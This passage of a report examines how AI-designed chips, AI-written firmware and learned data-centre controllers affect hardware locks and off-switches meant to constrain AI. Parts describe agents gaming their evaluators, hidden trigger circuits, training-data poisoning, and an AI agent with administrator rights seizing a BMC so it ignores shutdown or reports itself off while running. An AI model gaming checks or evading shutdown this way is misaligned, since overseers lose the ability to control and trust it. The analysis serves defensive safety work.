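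Outsiders can't easily tell how closely the models that helped design the chip are related to the ones it will run. Infobae reports that the project began with models such as o3 and ended with precursors of GPT-6 Astra, along with unreleased models specialised in chip design, and that OpenAI has not disclosed which of them did which task. Anyone assessing a safeguard designed this way would need that information. Without it, the safest assumption is that the model that helped design the safeguard and the model it constrains come from the same family.

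### What people kept

OpenAI has not attributed the chip's architecture to AI, and Tom's Hardware concludes that people remained responsible for it. OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed expertise in connectivity and other areas, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). The OpenAI team averaged fewer than 100 people. In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, Ho stresses that talented engineers guided the models throughout and that the company did not replace those engineers.

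Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the most candid account of what the AI contributed, on a podcast that OpenAI (2025) released in October, about a month before tape-out. The team took components that people had already optimised, applied a lot of computing power, and let the model find further improvements. This produced "massive area reductions" and shortened the schedule. But he did not think that any of the optimisations were beyond human designers. The experts would usually say afterwards that an optimisation had been on their list, but behind about twenty other items that would have taken them another month.

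He also said that, with a deadline approaching, the team could either stop to look at what the model had changed or let it continue and look afterwards. They let it continue. Major changes went in up to the day the team froze the RTL, according to ServeTheHome.

This is less reckless than it sounds, because a multiplier can be checked without anyone understanding its design. There are about 4.3 billion possible pairs of 16-bit numbers, and a computer running a million tests a second would get through them all in 72 minutes. Whether OpenAI did this is not public, but it could have. The gains it has disclosed are mostly in arithmetic, which is much easier to check than a lock because it has exact answers and, in this case, earlier human versions to compare against.

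### From AlphaChip to VerCore

Google's AlphaChip does one of the narrowest jobs. It learns by trial and error where to place the large blocks of a circuit, and it does not change what the circuit computes. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* reports that it produced layouts for three generations of Google's TPU accelerators, and that Google DeepMind described them as "superhuman". That description is disputed. The blog essay *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) recounts a 2025 test in which a team at the University of California, San Diego, ran Google's released model on public benchmarks and found that an older search method matched or beat it with less computing. For a safeguard, it matters more that these layouts were used in real chips than whether they were the best available. In Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are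 Using AI to Shape The Future*, AlphaChip's creators say that some of its placements were curved or doughnut-shaped, which human designers would not have risked.

Nvidia uses AI at several points in chip design. For each new manufacturing process, the company must redraw its library of 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which it assembles larger ones. In PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised*, its chief scientist, Bill Dally, says this used to take eight people about ten months. A program called NVCell now does it overnight on one graphics processor, with results that match or exceed the human ones. Another program designs adders that are 20 or 30% better than human designs and, in his words, "totally bizarre". This is the opposite of Brockman's experience, and it makes review harder, because an expert can quickly judge an optimisation they recognise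 from their own list but has much less to go on with a circuit that no person would have drawn.

The start-up Verkor gave its agent, Design Conductor, almost the whole job of designing a small processor called VerCore. The agent received a 219-word list of requirements, had access to manuals and standard tools, and produced several finished layouts in 12 hours. Krishna and colleagues describe how it wrote and reviewed its own design proposal, then wrote the RTL and tests for each module. It then ran whole programs and compared every step with Spike, an existing simulator of how such a processor should behave. One comparison showed that the processor was still carrying out instructions it should have skipped after a jump, and the agent traced the fault and wrote a diagnosis.

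The fixed point in this process was Spike, which the agent had not written. The agent did write the module tests, and a misunderstanding of the requirements could have gone into both the module and its test. VerCore has also never been manufactured. Kundu, in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*, notes that Verkor had validated it only in simulation and laid it out with an academic design kit. (An earlier chip that researchers designed in conversation with a language model did reach silicon, as NYU Tandon's *From “Chip Chat” to “Chip In Hand* reports. Redwood, a later accelerator for which AI also wrote firmware, has so far run only on a reconfigurable chip.)

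Jalapeño therefore shows an intermediate level of AI autonomy, but it is the strongest case of language models helping with the logic of a large commercial chip that has been made. More autonomous chip design is advancing quickly. In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) used agents to improve BOOM, an open-source processor core that Berkeley researchers had developed for more than a decade. People chose the goal and built the evaluation. After many months of work on the set-up, the final version ran for less than a month without human intervention and made the core 2.34 times as fast on a standard set of programs.

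### The checks between a proposal and a chip

Engineers first simulate the circuit by running a software model of it and comparing the output with a reference. Simulation works well on mistakes that show up often, but it covers very little of what a large circuit can do. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that the agent tested a 32-bit adder on 918,000 inputs, including known difficult cases. That is a thorough test for such a small unit, but it covers only about one in 20 trillion of the possible pairs of numbers.

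Speed is the other limit on testing. Cui and colleagues checked their final design on more than 30 trillion instructions. Software simulation runs thousands of instructions a second, so even at 10,000 a second the job would have taken 95 years. They instead used reconfigurable chips, which run millions a second and would finish in about five weeks at 10 million. A finished chip would take hours, but its circuitry can no longer be changed.

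Equivalence checking uses mathematics, rather than trial inputs, to check that two descriptions of a circuit behave identically. The two might be the RTL before and after an AI optimises it, or the RTL and the gates that software derives from it. The method suits the kind of work Brockman described, because the human version serves as the reference. But it misses any flaw present in both descriptions. It also misses changes that affect only physical behaviour, such as how much the circuit's timing can slip before it makes an error.

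Tests on the manufactured chip can reveal physical faults that no simulation included, but a chip that faithfully reproduces a bad design will pass any test that only compares it with that design. Fixing a mistake found at this stage requires a new version of the chip, which can be produced quickly. The first Jalapeño chips came back in May 2026, and by August a revised version with about 25% better performance per watt was in manufacture, according to Shan and colleagues, who expect production to ramp up gradually over 2027. If a chip included a lock, the months between the first samples and large-scale production would be the last good opportunity to let outsiders attack that lock.

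| Check | What it would miss | Does AI speed it up? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Behaviour that no test triggers; errors shared with the reference | Yes: agents write tests, run them and read the results |
| Equivalence checking | Flaws in both descriptions; weaknesses in physical behaviour | AI can revise a circuit until it passes; the comparison itself need not involve AI |
| Tests after manufacture | Flaws that the tests do not trigger | Yes: models wrote software for Jalapeño's lab tests |

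Independence is most likely to disappear unnoticed in the right-hand column. Ho's overnight agents worked on both the circuit and its verification. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote and verified the processor's code, while a person set goals and approved the work. Nvidia wants AI to shorten verification too, because Dally regards it as the main delay between a working model of a chip and tape-out. When Jalapeño's first chips arrived, OpenAI's models raised the speed of one test program from 0.31% of the chip's theoretical limit to 88.94% in about 40 hours, Infobae reports. This work is useful, and speed is easy to measure. But if the same model designs a lock, writes its tests and interprets the failures, those steps may be little better than a single check.

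Agents also learn to pass a check without fulfilling its purpose. Cui and colleagues warn that, without the right set-up, agents exploit quirks in the evaluator or look at results that should be hidden from them. They ran the evaluation in a sandbox that the agents could not access or change. They did this to get accurate speed figures for a research processor, but the precaution is at least as important for a lock on an AI chip. Letting agents adjust the design tools' settings, as Ho describes, is safe only if those settings do not include what the verification covers.

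### What follows for a lock

If OpenAI or a regulator added Petrie's security blocks to a later version of Jalapeño, AI's changes to the multipliers would pose little risk to them. A faulty multiplier gives wrong answers, which engineers would probably notice, but it doesn't bypass a security block. The danger would begin if AI also optimised the security blocks or the circuits around them.

A lock's most important requirement is that the chip must not work without a licence. A test suite containing only valid licences would pass a lock that opened for anything, so somebody has to specify the forbidden cases. AI systems that design chips are weakest where a requirement is missing. Igor Markov, a researcher in chip-design software, told Tom's Hardware that without a formal definition of the "best" chip, "you will play whack-a-mole". Krishna and colleagues found that when the specification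 didn't limit clock cycles per instruction, their agent sometimes produced a significantly slower processor. A benchmark would reveal that flaw, but might not reveal a lock that opens without a licence.

Optimisation can also weaken a lock. A check that rejects malformed licences takes up space and never improves a benchmark, so an agent scored on area and speed would do better by removing it, unless some test relied on it. The agent could do this without any hidden aim, by exploiting its evaluator, a habit that Cui and colleagues describe.

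Some weaknesses would leave a circuit's logic unchanged, so equivalence checking would miss them. Nvidia's adder program looks for designs that barely meet their timing requirement, because faster circuits tend to use more area and power. That is sensible for an adder, but a lock with no timing to spare may be easier to disrupt with the voltage jolts that Petrie lists among the possible attacks. This risk is inferred from how the optimiser works and would need testing on real circuits.

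Putting off human review, as Brockman chose to do at the deadline, does little harm where the automatic checks are close to complete. It is also riskier for a lock, because having a person read the design is one of the few ways to catch a requirement that nobody wrote down, and a review after tape-out comes too late for the chips already in production.

### Circuits hidden on purpose

Engineers also have to consider deliberately hidden malicious circuits that stay inactive until a rare condition arises, like the key-leaking function in the VeriChat example. Verkor's tests of an AI-designed encryption circuit illustrate how unlikely ordinary testing is to trigger one. Krishna and colleagues report that the agent ran standard published cases and about 100,000 random inputs. If a hidden function responded to one particular 32-bit pattern in a fixed part of the input, those random inputs would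 have about a one in 43,000 chance of triggering it. The 30 trillion instructions run at Berkeley are a far larger test, but they come from well-known benchmark programs, which a saboteur could study in advance.

Inspecting the code can work better than waiting for the trigger to occur by chance, as it did in the VeriChat example. But one success on one planted circuit does not establish a detection rate, and the result would mean less if the AI assistant that helped find the circuit were related to the model that wrote it. Equivalence checking can reveal an added function, however rare its trigger, if a trusted description of the design existed before the AI touched it, because the two versions would behave differently. It does not help if the AI also wrote the first description.

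A person could also sabotage a chip by poisoning the model's training data with circuit code that contains a subtle flaw, which the model might then reproduce for engineers who had done nothing wrong. For a company's own model, the obvious target is its internal design data. Nvidia trained its in-house assistant ChipNeMo on its proprietary design documents, including the RTL of every GPU it had ever designed, Dally says in PC Gamer. Outsiders would struggle to tamper with that collection, but an insider might not. General models learn from the open internet, where anyone can publish circuit code. Some people in the industry suggested that VerCore's task was easier because open-source processors may have been in the models' training data. Krishna and colleagues call this criticism of their results "specious". Even so, if a model can learn good circuit design from public code, it can presumably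 pick up flaws from it too.

Poisoning undermines a defence that otherwise looks strong, which is to have another developer's model check the first model's work. The two models have no common motive for sabotage, but both may have learned from the same poisoned public code. The second model would then be less likely to catch the effects of poisoning than those of a hidden aim that only the first model has.

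### Have engineers not always trusted machines?

Many chip designers would find all this exaggerated. Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns circuit code into layouts, and SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer* states that no chip designed since the mid-1980s would exist without it. Nobody checks the position of every transistor in a chip with 80 billion of them. Markov told Tom's Hardware that "EDA has always been a type of AI, because it automated what people did." He points out that people once considered routing wires a distinctly human skill, and that it later became an undergraduate exercise.

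He is right that trust in a chip has long depended on checking the output rather than reading the design. A correct multiplier is correct whoever or whatever designed it. The reply also refutes the idea that people fully understood their chips until AI arrived. The old tools already created shared causes of failure, since a few suppliers sell design software to most of the industry and a fault in it could affect many companies' chips.

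The argument is less convincing for a lock on an AI chip. Unlike a program that routes wires, a language model can be related to the model that the lock is meant to limit, might have aims that its developers did not intend, and can work on both the circuit and the tests used to verify it. Decades of experience with design software provide good evidence about programs that route wires, but not much about language models.

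Nothing public suggests that any of this went wrong in Jalapeño. The case shows that an AI company will let its own models change a chip until the last day of design, for good commercial reasons, but those reasons are much weaker for a lock. Petrie's blocks would take up only about 0.5% of a large chip, so making them 10% smaller, as AI did with Jalapeño's matrix units, would save 0.05% of the chip. A company could have people write the blocks, freeze them before the agents start, and have a separate team check that each later change to the surrounding circuits doesn't alter the lock's behaviour. The checking would take the most work, because Petrie's blocks work by being entangled with the circuits for ordinary arithmetic and data traffic, which the agents are meant to improve.

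## Firmware written by AI and firmware shared by many servers

A manufacturer can replace the firmware around a lock years after the chip leaves the factory, so freezing the lock's circuits before AI agents start work does not protect that firmware. Firmware is an attractive place for safeguards because an update can add a control to chips that customers already own, but one bad release can also reach all of those chips.

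### How a server starts

A server runs several programs in turn before it does any useful work. In a well-protected machine, each program checks the next.

1. A small program in read-only memory runs first. The factory fixes it in the silicon, so no later update can change it.
2. This boot code reads the firmware from a memory chip and checks its digital signature against the manufacturer's public key. If the signature is wrong, the start-up stops.
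3. The firmware sets up the memory, processors and network cards, then checks the signature of the program that loads the operating system.
4. The operating system takes over and starts everything else, including any AI model.

A flaw at one step can undermine every later step, since the operating system cannot reliably inspect the firmware that started it. AI accelerators contain their own small controllers, which start in much the same way.

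Most servers also have a second, smaller computer on the motherboard called the baseboard management controller (BMC), which has its own processor and firmware. According to the security company Greenbone, it keeps working when the server is off or has crashed. An administrator in another city can use it to turn the server on or off, restart it or install a new operating system. TechSpot's *Critical flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware puts thousands of servers at risk* notes that this access works below the operating system, so ordinary security software cannot detect or block an intruder who uses it.

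### Controls that depend on firmware

The management controller is the quickest way to stop thousands of AI servers without sending anyone into the building. An operator sends a command over the network, and each controller turns off its server's main power. The power cut is physical, but it happens only if the controller's firmware carries out the command.

Some proposals would put further controls in the firmware of the AI chips themselves. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to know where high-end AI chips are, so that smugglers cannot supply them to terrorists or hostile states. They describe adding location checks through a firmware update as a "tame" technical problem, meaning one with clear boundaries and criteria for success. They call enforcing export controls and verifying that owners have scrapped old chips "wicked" problems.

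One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem further away by adding delay, but cannot make the signal travel faster. But if a bug in the firmware lets the owner copy the secret key, a cheap computer near the trusted server can answer for a chip on another continent. Writing a firmware update that adds this check may well be straightforward, but making it withstand an owner who wants to cheat is harder.

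A firmware update could also add a licence check to existing chips. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie describes his earlier proposal to do this using security hardware the chips already contain. Such a check would be easier to defeat than one built into the silicon, but a built-in check can only protect chips that have not yet been made.

### One flaw in many makers' servers

In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, management-controller firmware that AMI supplies to server makers. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, scored 10.0, the maximum, on the standard severity scale, according to The Hacker News (2025). It let an attacker without a password get past the login on Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers remotely, by sending a specially crafted web request. Greenbone classes the flaw as authentication bypass by spoofing. In a typical case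 of this kind, a system accepts a request because of the address it seems to come from, which the sender can forge.

Competing brands used the same firmware. An advisory from the UAE Cyber Security Council lists Asus, Lenovo, HPE and ASRock among the affected vendors, and Greenbone adds Tyan. Daily Security Review's *Critical MegaRAC Bug Lets Attackers Hijack and Brick Servers* reports that the models confirmed as vulnerable include HPE's Cray XD670, a server built for AI work. A data-centre owner who bought from three of these companies to avoid relying on one could still have had the same flaw in every server. In Rausand's terms, the shared software was the coupling factor, and AI had no known part in the flaw.

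Fixing the flaw took time, first at AMI and then at each server maker. MITRE's *CVE-2024-54085* (2025), the official record, shows that AMI reserved the catalogue number on 28 November 2024 and published the entry on 11 March 2025, the day it released a fix. Each server maker then had to build the fix into its own firmware and pass it to customers. HPE and Lenovo issued updates, but GIXtools' *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns* describes manufacturers overall as slow to do this. By June, attackers were exploiting the flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-54085*, the entry in Spain's national database, lists several reports of this, and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued a warning. The warning is good evidence of real attacks, but it does not show how many servers the attackers reached.

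Eclypsium's researchers found the flaw while studying the fix for a similar login bypass in the same product, disclosed in July 2023. That fix had left this flaw in place for well over a year.

An attacker could force a server into endless restarts or permanently damage it by raising the voltage. Either would be expensive for the owner, but it would stop the AI system rather than free it. Tampering with the controller's firmware is more dangerous for a safeguard, because altered firmware could ignore the command to switch off, or report that the server is off while it keeps running. An operator who relied on the controller's status report would not notice, but a separate electricity meter would show that the server was still drawing power.

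Attackers could reach the controller over the network or from the server itself, through an internal connection. An AI agent that gained administrator rights on its own server might therefore have been able to take over the controller meant to switch it off. This would be the closest of the links described earlier, in which the constrained model acts on its safeguard while running. An owner can reduce the risk by disabling the internal connection and keeping the management network separate from the one that AI agents use, but an administrator's compromised computer could still connect the two networks.

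### Redwood, with one author for circuit, tests and firmware

AMI's flaw spread because many companies bought the same code. AI can create a shared source of flaws within a single product by writing all of its parts. The clearest example is Redwood (unrelated to Redwood Research), an accelerator that the start-up Architect Labs announced in August 2026. *Redwood* (2026) reports that two human architects wrote a high-level specification and that, in under two weeks, the company's AI system produced the circuit code, test environments, formal proofs, firmware and the programs that run on the chip, "with no human intervention below the specification". When the architects changed the specification, a newly verified version was running in less than 48 hours.

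Architect Labs has not yet sent Redwood's design for manufacture. Redwood runs at 250 MHz on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip, according to Buntz (2026), *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano*. The claim that it beats the Jetson, Nvidia's small robotics computer, is a projection. Redwood's measured speed with a small language model is 12.1 tokens (pieces of text) per second, compared with 28 for the Nvidia device, according to iXBT's *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026). Architect Labs expects a manufactured version to reach 49 and is preparing to have one made.

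If one AI writes a chip's circuit, tests and firmware, a single misreading of the specification could get past every check. Suppose the specification for the chip's lock says, "The chip must stop unless it receives a valid licence every 24 hours." The architects mean a new licence each time, but the AI takes "valid" to mean only that the signature is genuine, so its circuit accepts a licence that the chip has already used. Its tests cover genuine licences, forged licences and missing licences, but not reused ones, so the circuit passes them all. Its firmware saves the last licence and presents it again every day, which is a sensible convenience under the AI's reading. As a result, the chip never stops once it has received one licence.

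Formal proofs would not necessarily help, because the AI would have to translate the same written requirement into the statement it proves. Using a separate designer and tester would work better. If each independently misunderstood a given requirement one time in 20, both would misunderstand it one time in 400, and perhaps not in the same way. With a single author, the figure stays at one in 20. The experiments cited by Littlewood and Strigini showed that even separate human teams do not make fully independent mistakes, so the real advantage is smaller.

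Redwood's tests could have missed a flaw like the one in the licence example, despite their reported coverage of 95%. Code coverage measures how much of the circuit code ran during testing, and functional coverage measures how many of the planned situations the tests reached. Both could be 100% in the licence example, because nobody had planned for a reused licence. Since the AI generated Redwood's test environments, it probably also chose many of the situations to test.

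Some of the checks on Redwood came from outside Architect Labs. The company used commercial verification tools alongside its own, and the chip runs Llama and Qwen, language models from other companies that would produce nonsense if the arithmetic were badly wrong. iXBT reports that the first circuit version moved from simulation to the FPGA showed no errors. These results are fairly good evidence that the AI can build a working accelerator. They would be much weaker evidence that a lock works, because a language model runs just as well on a chip whose lock is permanently open.

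A milder version of the problem has already appeared in an AI-designed circuit. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes an AI agent for research, reports a circuit for matrix arithmetic that gave bit-exact results in two checks. The first ran the RTL code on random and extreme inputs and on a sample workload, and the second ran the finished gates on the sample workload alone. But the circuit relies on its weights loading in exactly eight clock cycles, and the test program always loads them that way, so the checks show that the circuit works only under that condition. The design's notebook states this assumption, so an honest user can respect it, but someone trying to defeat a safeguard would deliberately violate such an assumption, for example by loading the weights in nine cycles.

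A single setting can also undermine a check. The online textbook MLSysBook gives the example of an instruction that makes the timing software ignore a path through the circuit. If that path matters, the instruction removes a real violation from the report, and the design appears to have improved.

Cognichip, another start-up, also has one AI system design and verify circuits. Its chief product officer, Stelios Diamantidis, says "our system is self-verified" in Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*. Cognichip says it has worked with customers more than 40 times, on designs including microcontrollers and encryption engines, both of which a chip lock might need. Diamantidis adds that a change in the circuit code automatically appears in the higher-level description of the design. This saves work, but a reviewer who compares the two may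 miss an error in the code because the description has been updated to match it.

### A more precise specification

Architect Labs has since dealt with part of the problem. In November 2026 it presented a processor design called Frostbite. Its AI agents wrote the specification in ASL, the company's own formal language. The team says English can't capture every detail or catch every mistake, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*. ASL translates into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Hardwareluxx's *Frostbite* reports more than 800,000 lines of Lean for the design's 31 hardware blocks.

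A formal specification would have forced whoever wrote the licence rule to say whether a used licence counts as valid. That is an improvement, but the writer could still give the wrong answer. Frostbite's instruction set, simulator and circuit all derive from the same specification, so a mistake in it would affect all three. People chose the programs that Frostbite had to run well and the criteria for judging it, and left the specification to the agents. An earlier 141-page description by the agents contained many figures far from physically possible, and it was deleted after they produced the first circuit code.

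Frostbite's results also suggest testing an AI's design on cases the AI has not seen. In simulation, Frostbite delivered 6.02 times the performance per watt of a conventional processor core on the ten programs used to tune the design, but 3.83 times on 15 programs held back until the end. The two groups of programs may differ in other ways, but one would expect such a gap when a designer has seen some of the tests. The people who specify a lock could write a set of forbidden cases by hand, such as a reused licence, an expired one or a clock set back by a day, and keep them from the AI until the design is finished. This would take two architects a few days and would also give the specification a second reading.

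### How much code AI writes, and how much people steer

Redwood is an extreme case, but AI now writes most of the new code at several leading AI companies. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that AI's share of new code at Google rose from 25% in 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's products in May 2026, up from a few percent in February 2025. These figures cover all kinds of code, and the share of the world's firmware written by AI is not publicly known.

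AI can write most of a company's code without deciding what that code should do. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, finds that AI research is becoming partly automated but that people remain involved. According to the report's figures, as given in iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI writes more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of changes still need human work and people check every change before release. The share of changes that engineers delegate entirely to an agent grew from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

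On these figures, DeepMind is a long way from Redwood's method. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the lab, also said in late November that it would keep human oversight as AI helps to build its successors. But human oversight can mean anything from reading the code carefully to glancing at a list of passed tests, and the amount of code to check is growing. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. If they spent the same total time on review, each line would get an eighth of the attention, unless AI did some of the reviewing.

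Some evidence suggests that quality has not suffered. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, says that the company now withdraws a third fewer code changes because of bugs and other problems. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports that he also calls the 75% figure "meaningless", because AI now influences all the code that Google's engineers touch. His figure for withdrawn changes is encouraging for ordinary software, where users complain when something breaks. But a location check that accepts false answers or a lock that accepts old licences generates no complaints, and the owner, who benefits from the flaw, has no reason to report it.

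### What a signature proves

The signature check in the boot sequence can detect changes made to firmware after the manufacturer signed it, but not problems that were already there. To sign a release, the manufacturer's software condenses the file into a short fingerprint and signs the fingerprint with a private key. Changing even one bit of the file changes the fingerprint, so the signature no longer matches. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with access to the key signed this exact file. If the key is safe and the boot code works, the check stops a server from running firmware that an outsider has altered.

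A signature does not show that the code is correct. The official record lists MegaRAC versions from 12.0 up to the fix in 12.7, and from 13.0 up to 13.5, as vulnerable. AMI released these versions itself, so a check on who had released them would have accepted them all. Similarly, a signature on Redwood's firmware would prove that it came from Architect Labs, but not that the AI had interpreted the specification correctly.

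Old signatures also make it harder to enforce any control delivered as an update. If a government required a licence check in the firmware of existing chips, the previous version, without the check, would still carry a valid signature, so an owner could reinstall it. Manufacturers can prevent this with a counter made of fuses that the chip can burn but never restore. The boot code then rejects any firmware with a lower version number than the counter shows. But if the fixed boot code was not designed to check such a counter, an update cannot reliably add that protection. Burning the fuses also prevents the owner from going back to the old firmware if the new version turns out to be faulty.

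A signature is evidence of firmware's quality only to the extent that the firmware was checked before signing. If an AI writes the firmware and its tests, and a server automatically signs whatever passes, the signature adds no human judgement. A manufacturer could instead require a second signature from an outside examiner who builds the file from its source code, confirms that it matches the release and tests whether it blocks what it is meant to forbid. This is realistic for a licence check of a few thousand lines, which people can read in full, but much harder for a management controller, whose firmware usually includes an entire operating system. A safeguard's code should therefore be separate and small enough to examine on its own.

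## AI control of data-centre cooling and power

Even a lock whose circuit and firmware people have checked line by line depends on the data centre's power and cooling, which AI systems now adjust during operation. These adjustments don't change the lock, but they can use up the spare capacity that lets people switch off an AI controller and return to something simpler.

### Google's cooling controller

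In 2016 Google and DeepMind built a system that recommended ways to save energy on cooling. Staff carried out the recommendations by hand and found this too much work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system's successor, which adjusted the equipment directly every five minutes.

1. Software in the cloud collected readings from thousands of sensors in the data centre.
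2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The system chose the actions that would use the least energy without breaking its safety constraints, and sent them to the data centre.
4. The local control system checked the actions against constraints of its own, then carried them out.

The designers built in eight safety mechanisms.

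| Mechanism | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimates | Ruled out actions in which the system had low confidence |
| Two-layer verification | Checked each action in the cloud and again on site |
| Constant communication | Kept the cloud software and the physical plant in contact |
| Continuous monitoring | Watched for breaches of the safety constraints |
| Automatic failover | Put the plant into a neutral state after a breach |
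| Smooth transfer | Prevented sudden changes during a failover |
| Rules and heuristics | Ran the plant when the AI was not in control |
| Human override | Took precedence over anything the AI did |

The on-site check contributed most to independence because it applied its own limits regardless of what the neural networks computed. But its contribution depended on where those limits came from, because if an engineer had typed the same wrong temperature into both lists, both layers would have approved the same bad action.

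Energy savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, while the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao calculated the savings by comparing the energy used per unit of cooling with the plant's past performance. They had confined the system to a narrow range of settings, which gave up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

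Operators could leave AI control whenever they liked. If energy per unit of cooling has fallen by 30%, going back to the old rules raises it by 43%. That is expensive, but the old rules had cooled data centres for years and could do so again. At least one of the AI's discoveries even added cooling margin, by using winter weather to make the water colder than usual.

### A controller that acts before the water warms

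Jim Gao, who led DeepMind's energy team, later co-founded Phaidra, which sells learned controllers for AI data centres. These buildings are harder to cool than Google's were in 2018. Liquid flows over metal plates on the chips and carries their heat to a coolant distribution unit, which transfers it to the building's water system. The usual controller for this unit measures the coolant's temperature and corrects any error according to its size, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing.

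Thousands of chips in a training run can go from idle to full power within seconds. Coolant warms slowly, so the cooling system responds three to five minutes late, according to Phaidra (2026). The coolant then overshoots its set temperature, and the chips slow down to prevent damage. Operators guard against this by running the water colder than necessary.

Phaidra's controller reads the electrical power of each rack, which jumps as soon as the chips start working harder, and adjusts the distribution unit before most of the heat has reached the coolant. This cuts the delay to under 10 seconds. Phaidra and its partners compared the controller with a well-tuned conventional one on an Nvidia cluster that was training language models and on Nvidia systems at CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company. Overshoot during sudden increases in load fell by 75–80%, which Phaidra's *Liquid Cooling Agent* reports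 as a drop in spikes from 5–6°C to about 1°C. CoreWeave is now extending the controller to the rest of its liquid-cooled machines.

The results come from a white paper by Phaidra, Nvidia, CoreWeave and the data-centre operator Applied Digital, all of which have a commercial interest in them. Side-by-side tests on working systems are still good evidence that the spikes shrink, but weaker evidence about rare events. For example, a power sensor stuck at a low reading would cause this controller to make errors, but would not affect one that measures temperature.

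It is also unclear how long any test result stays valid. Phaidra's *Creating AI agents for gigawatt-scale AI factories with NVIDIA Omniverse DSX Blueprint* (2025) says the company trained the controller on a simulated copy of an Nvidia system, then let it learn on the real one for several hours without human intervention. Phaidra's *Orchestrating AI factory cooling at gigawatt scale* (2026), written in the voice of an operator who once worked on a nuclear submarine, presents this as an advantage: "the safety system was learning in real time". Safety engineers would normally want the controller to stay fixed, because they approve a particular version of a device, and a controller that keeps learning may no longer be that version.

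### More chips on the same supply

Owners can use up electrical margin in much the same way. Planners have traditionally reserved enough power for every rack to draw its maximum at once, although racks seldom do. Nvidia's Dynamic Power Software (DPS) makes the unused part available to other racks. DPS is part of DSX, a platform for building and running AI data centres. Nvidia (2026) says DSX can fit up to 40% more GPUs into a fixed power budget. DPS appears to be a conventional control program rather than a learned model, but it has the same effect on margin.

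Every few seconds, DPS reads how much power the chips are using and sends each one a new limit. Nvidia says the limits pass through each server's baseboard management controller, over the Redfish interface. The MegaRAC flaw exposed the same kind of controller through the same interface. Nvidia's *Inference power pilot*, a guide to trying DPS on four racks, also requires the system to hold login details for every server's management controller. Unless the owner restricts what those logins can do, anyone who took over the power software might also gain control of the remote off-switches.

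DPS is still a developer preview, and Nvidia advises against running it in production outside authorised collaborations. IT-Online reports that in a test by the cloud company Lambda, DPS made room for 19% more GPU capacity within a fixed power budget. That is about half the gain Nvidia projects for its newest systems, though Lambda used an older type.

The start-up Utilidata puts a faster controller, called Karman, inside the rack. According to Utilidata's *AI Data Center to Receive 50% Capacity Boost with AI Power Orchestration* (2026), Karman takes more than a million samples a second, responds in under 20 milliseconds, and provides "software-defined safety mechanisms" that let operators install many more GPUs on their existing power equipment. The first customer, NexGen Cloud, hopes to gain up to 50% more usable capacity at a site in Montreal, which Utilidata (2026) expected to go live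 in June.

Unlike an ordinary safety device, which guards a load that would be there anyway, Karman leads the owner to install extra chips. Removing it later therefore leaves a bigger hazard than the site had before Karman was installed.

### The price of switching back

Nvidia's pilot shows how this works for electricity. Three racks of its GB300 systems, at up to 135 kW each, fill a budget of 405 kW. DPS fits a fourth rack into the same budget by holding the four to an average of 75% of their maximum power. If an operator stops trusting the software and removes it while all four racks are busy, the chips return to their default limits and the racks can draw up to 540 kW, a third more than the budget.

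Nothing happens as long as the racks average less than about 101 kW each. If a training run takes them all to full power, it overloads the equipment that feeds all four racks. The rack breakers should not open, because Nvidia advises owners to size the wiring at each rack for the highest power setting. If 405 kW is the shared equipment's true limit and its breaker opens, all four racks lose power together. Shutting down one rack before removing the software is the safe order, but it takes a quarter of the machines out of service.

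A DPS crash might do less harm than a deliberate switch-off. Nvidia warns that a leftover power limit can stay on a chip until somebody clears it, so if DPS froze, its last limits would probably remain in force. Those limits should still add up to no more than the budget.

Suppose the chips slow down when the coolant passes 45°C, and the operator wants a 1°C margin. Temperature spikes are 6°C with the old controller and 1°C with the learned one, in line with Phaidra's figures.

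| Controller | Set temperature | Peak during a spike | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 38°C | 44°C | 1°C |
| Learned | 43°C | 44°C | 1°C |
| Old again, water still warm | 43°C | 49°C | −4°C |

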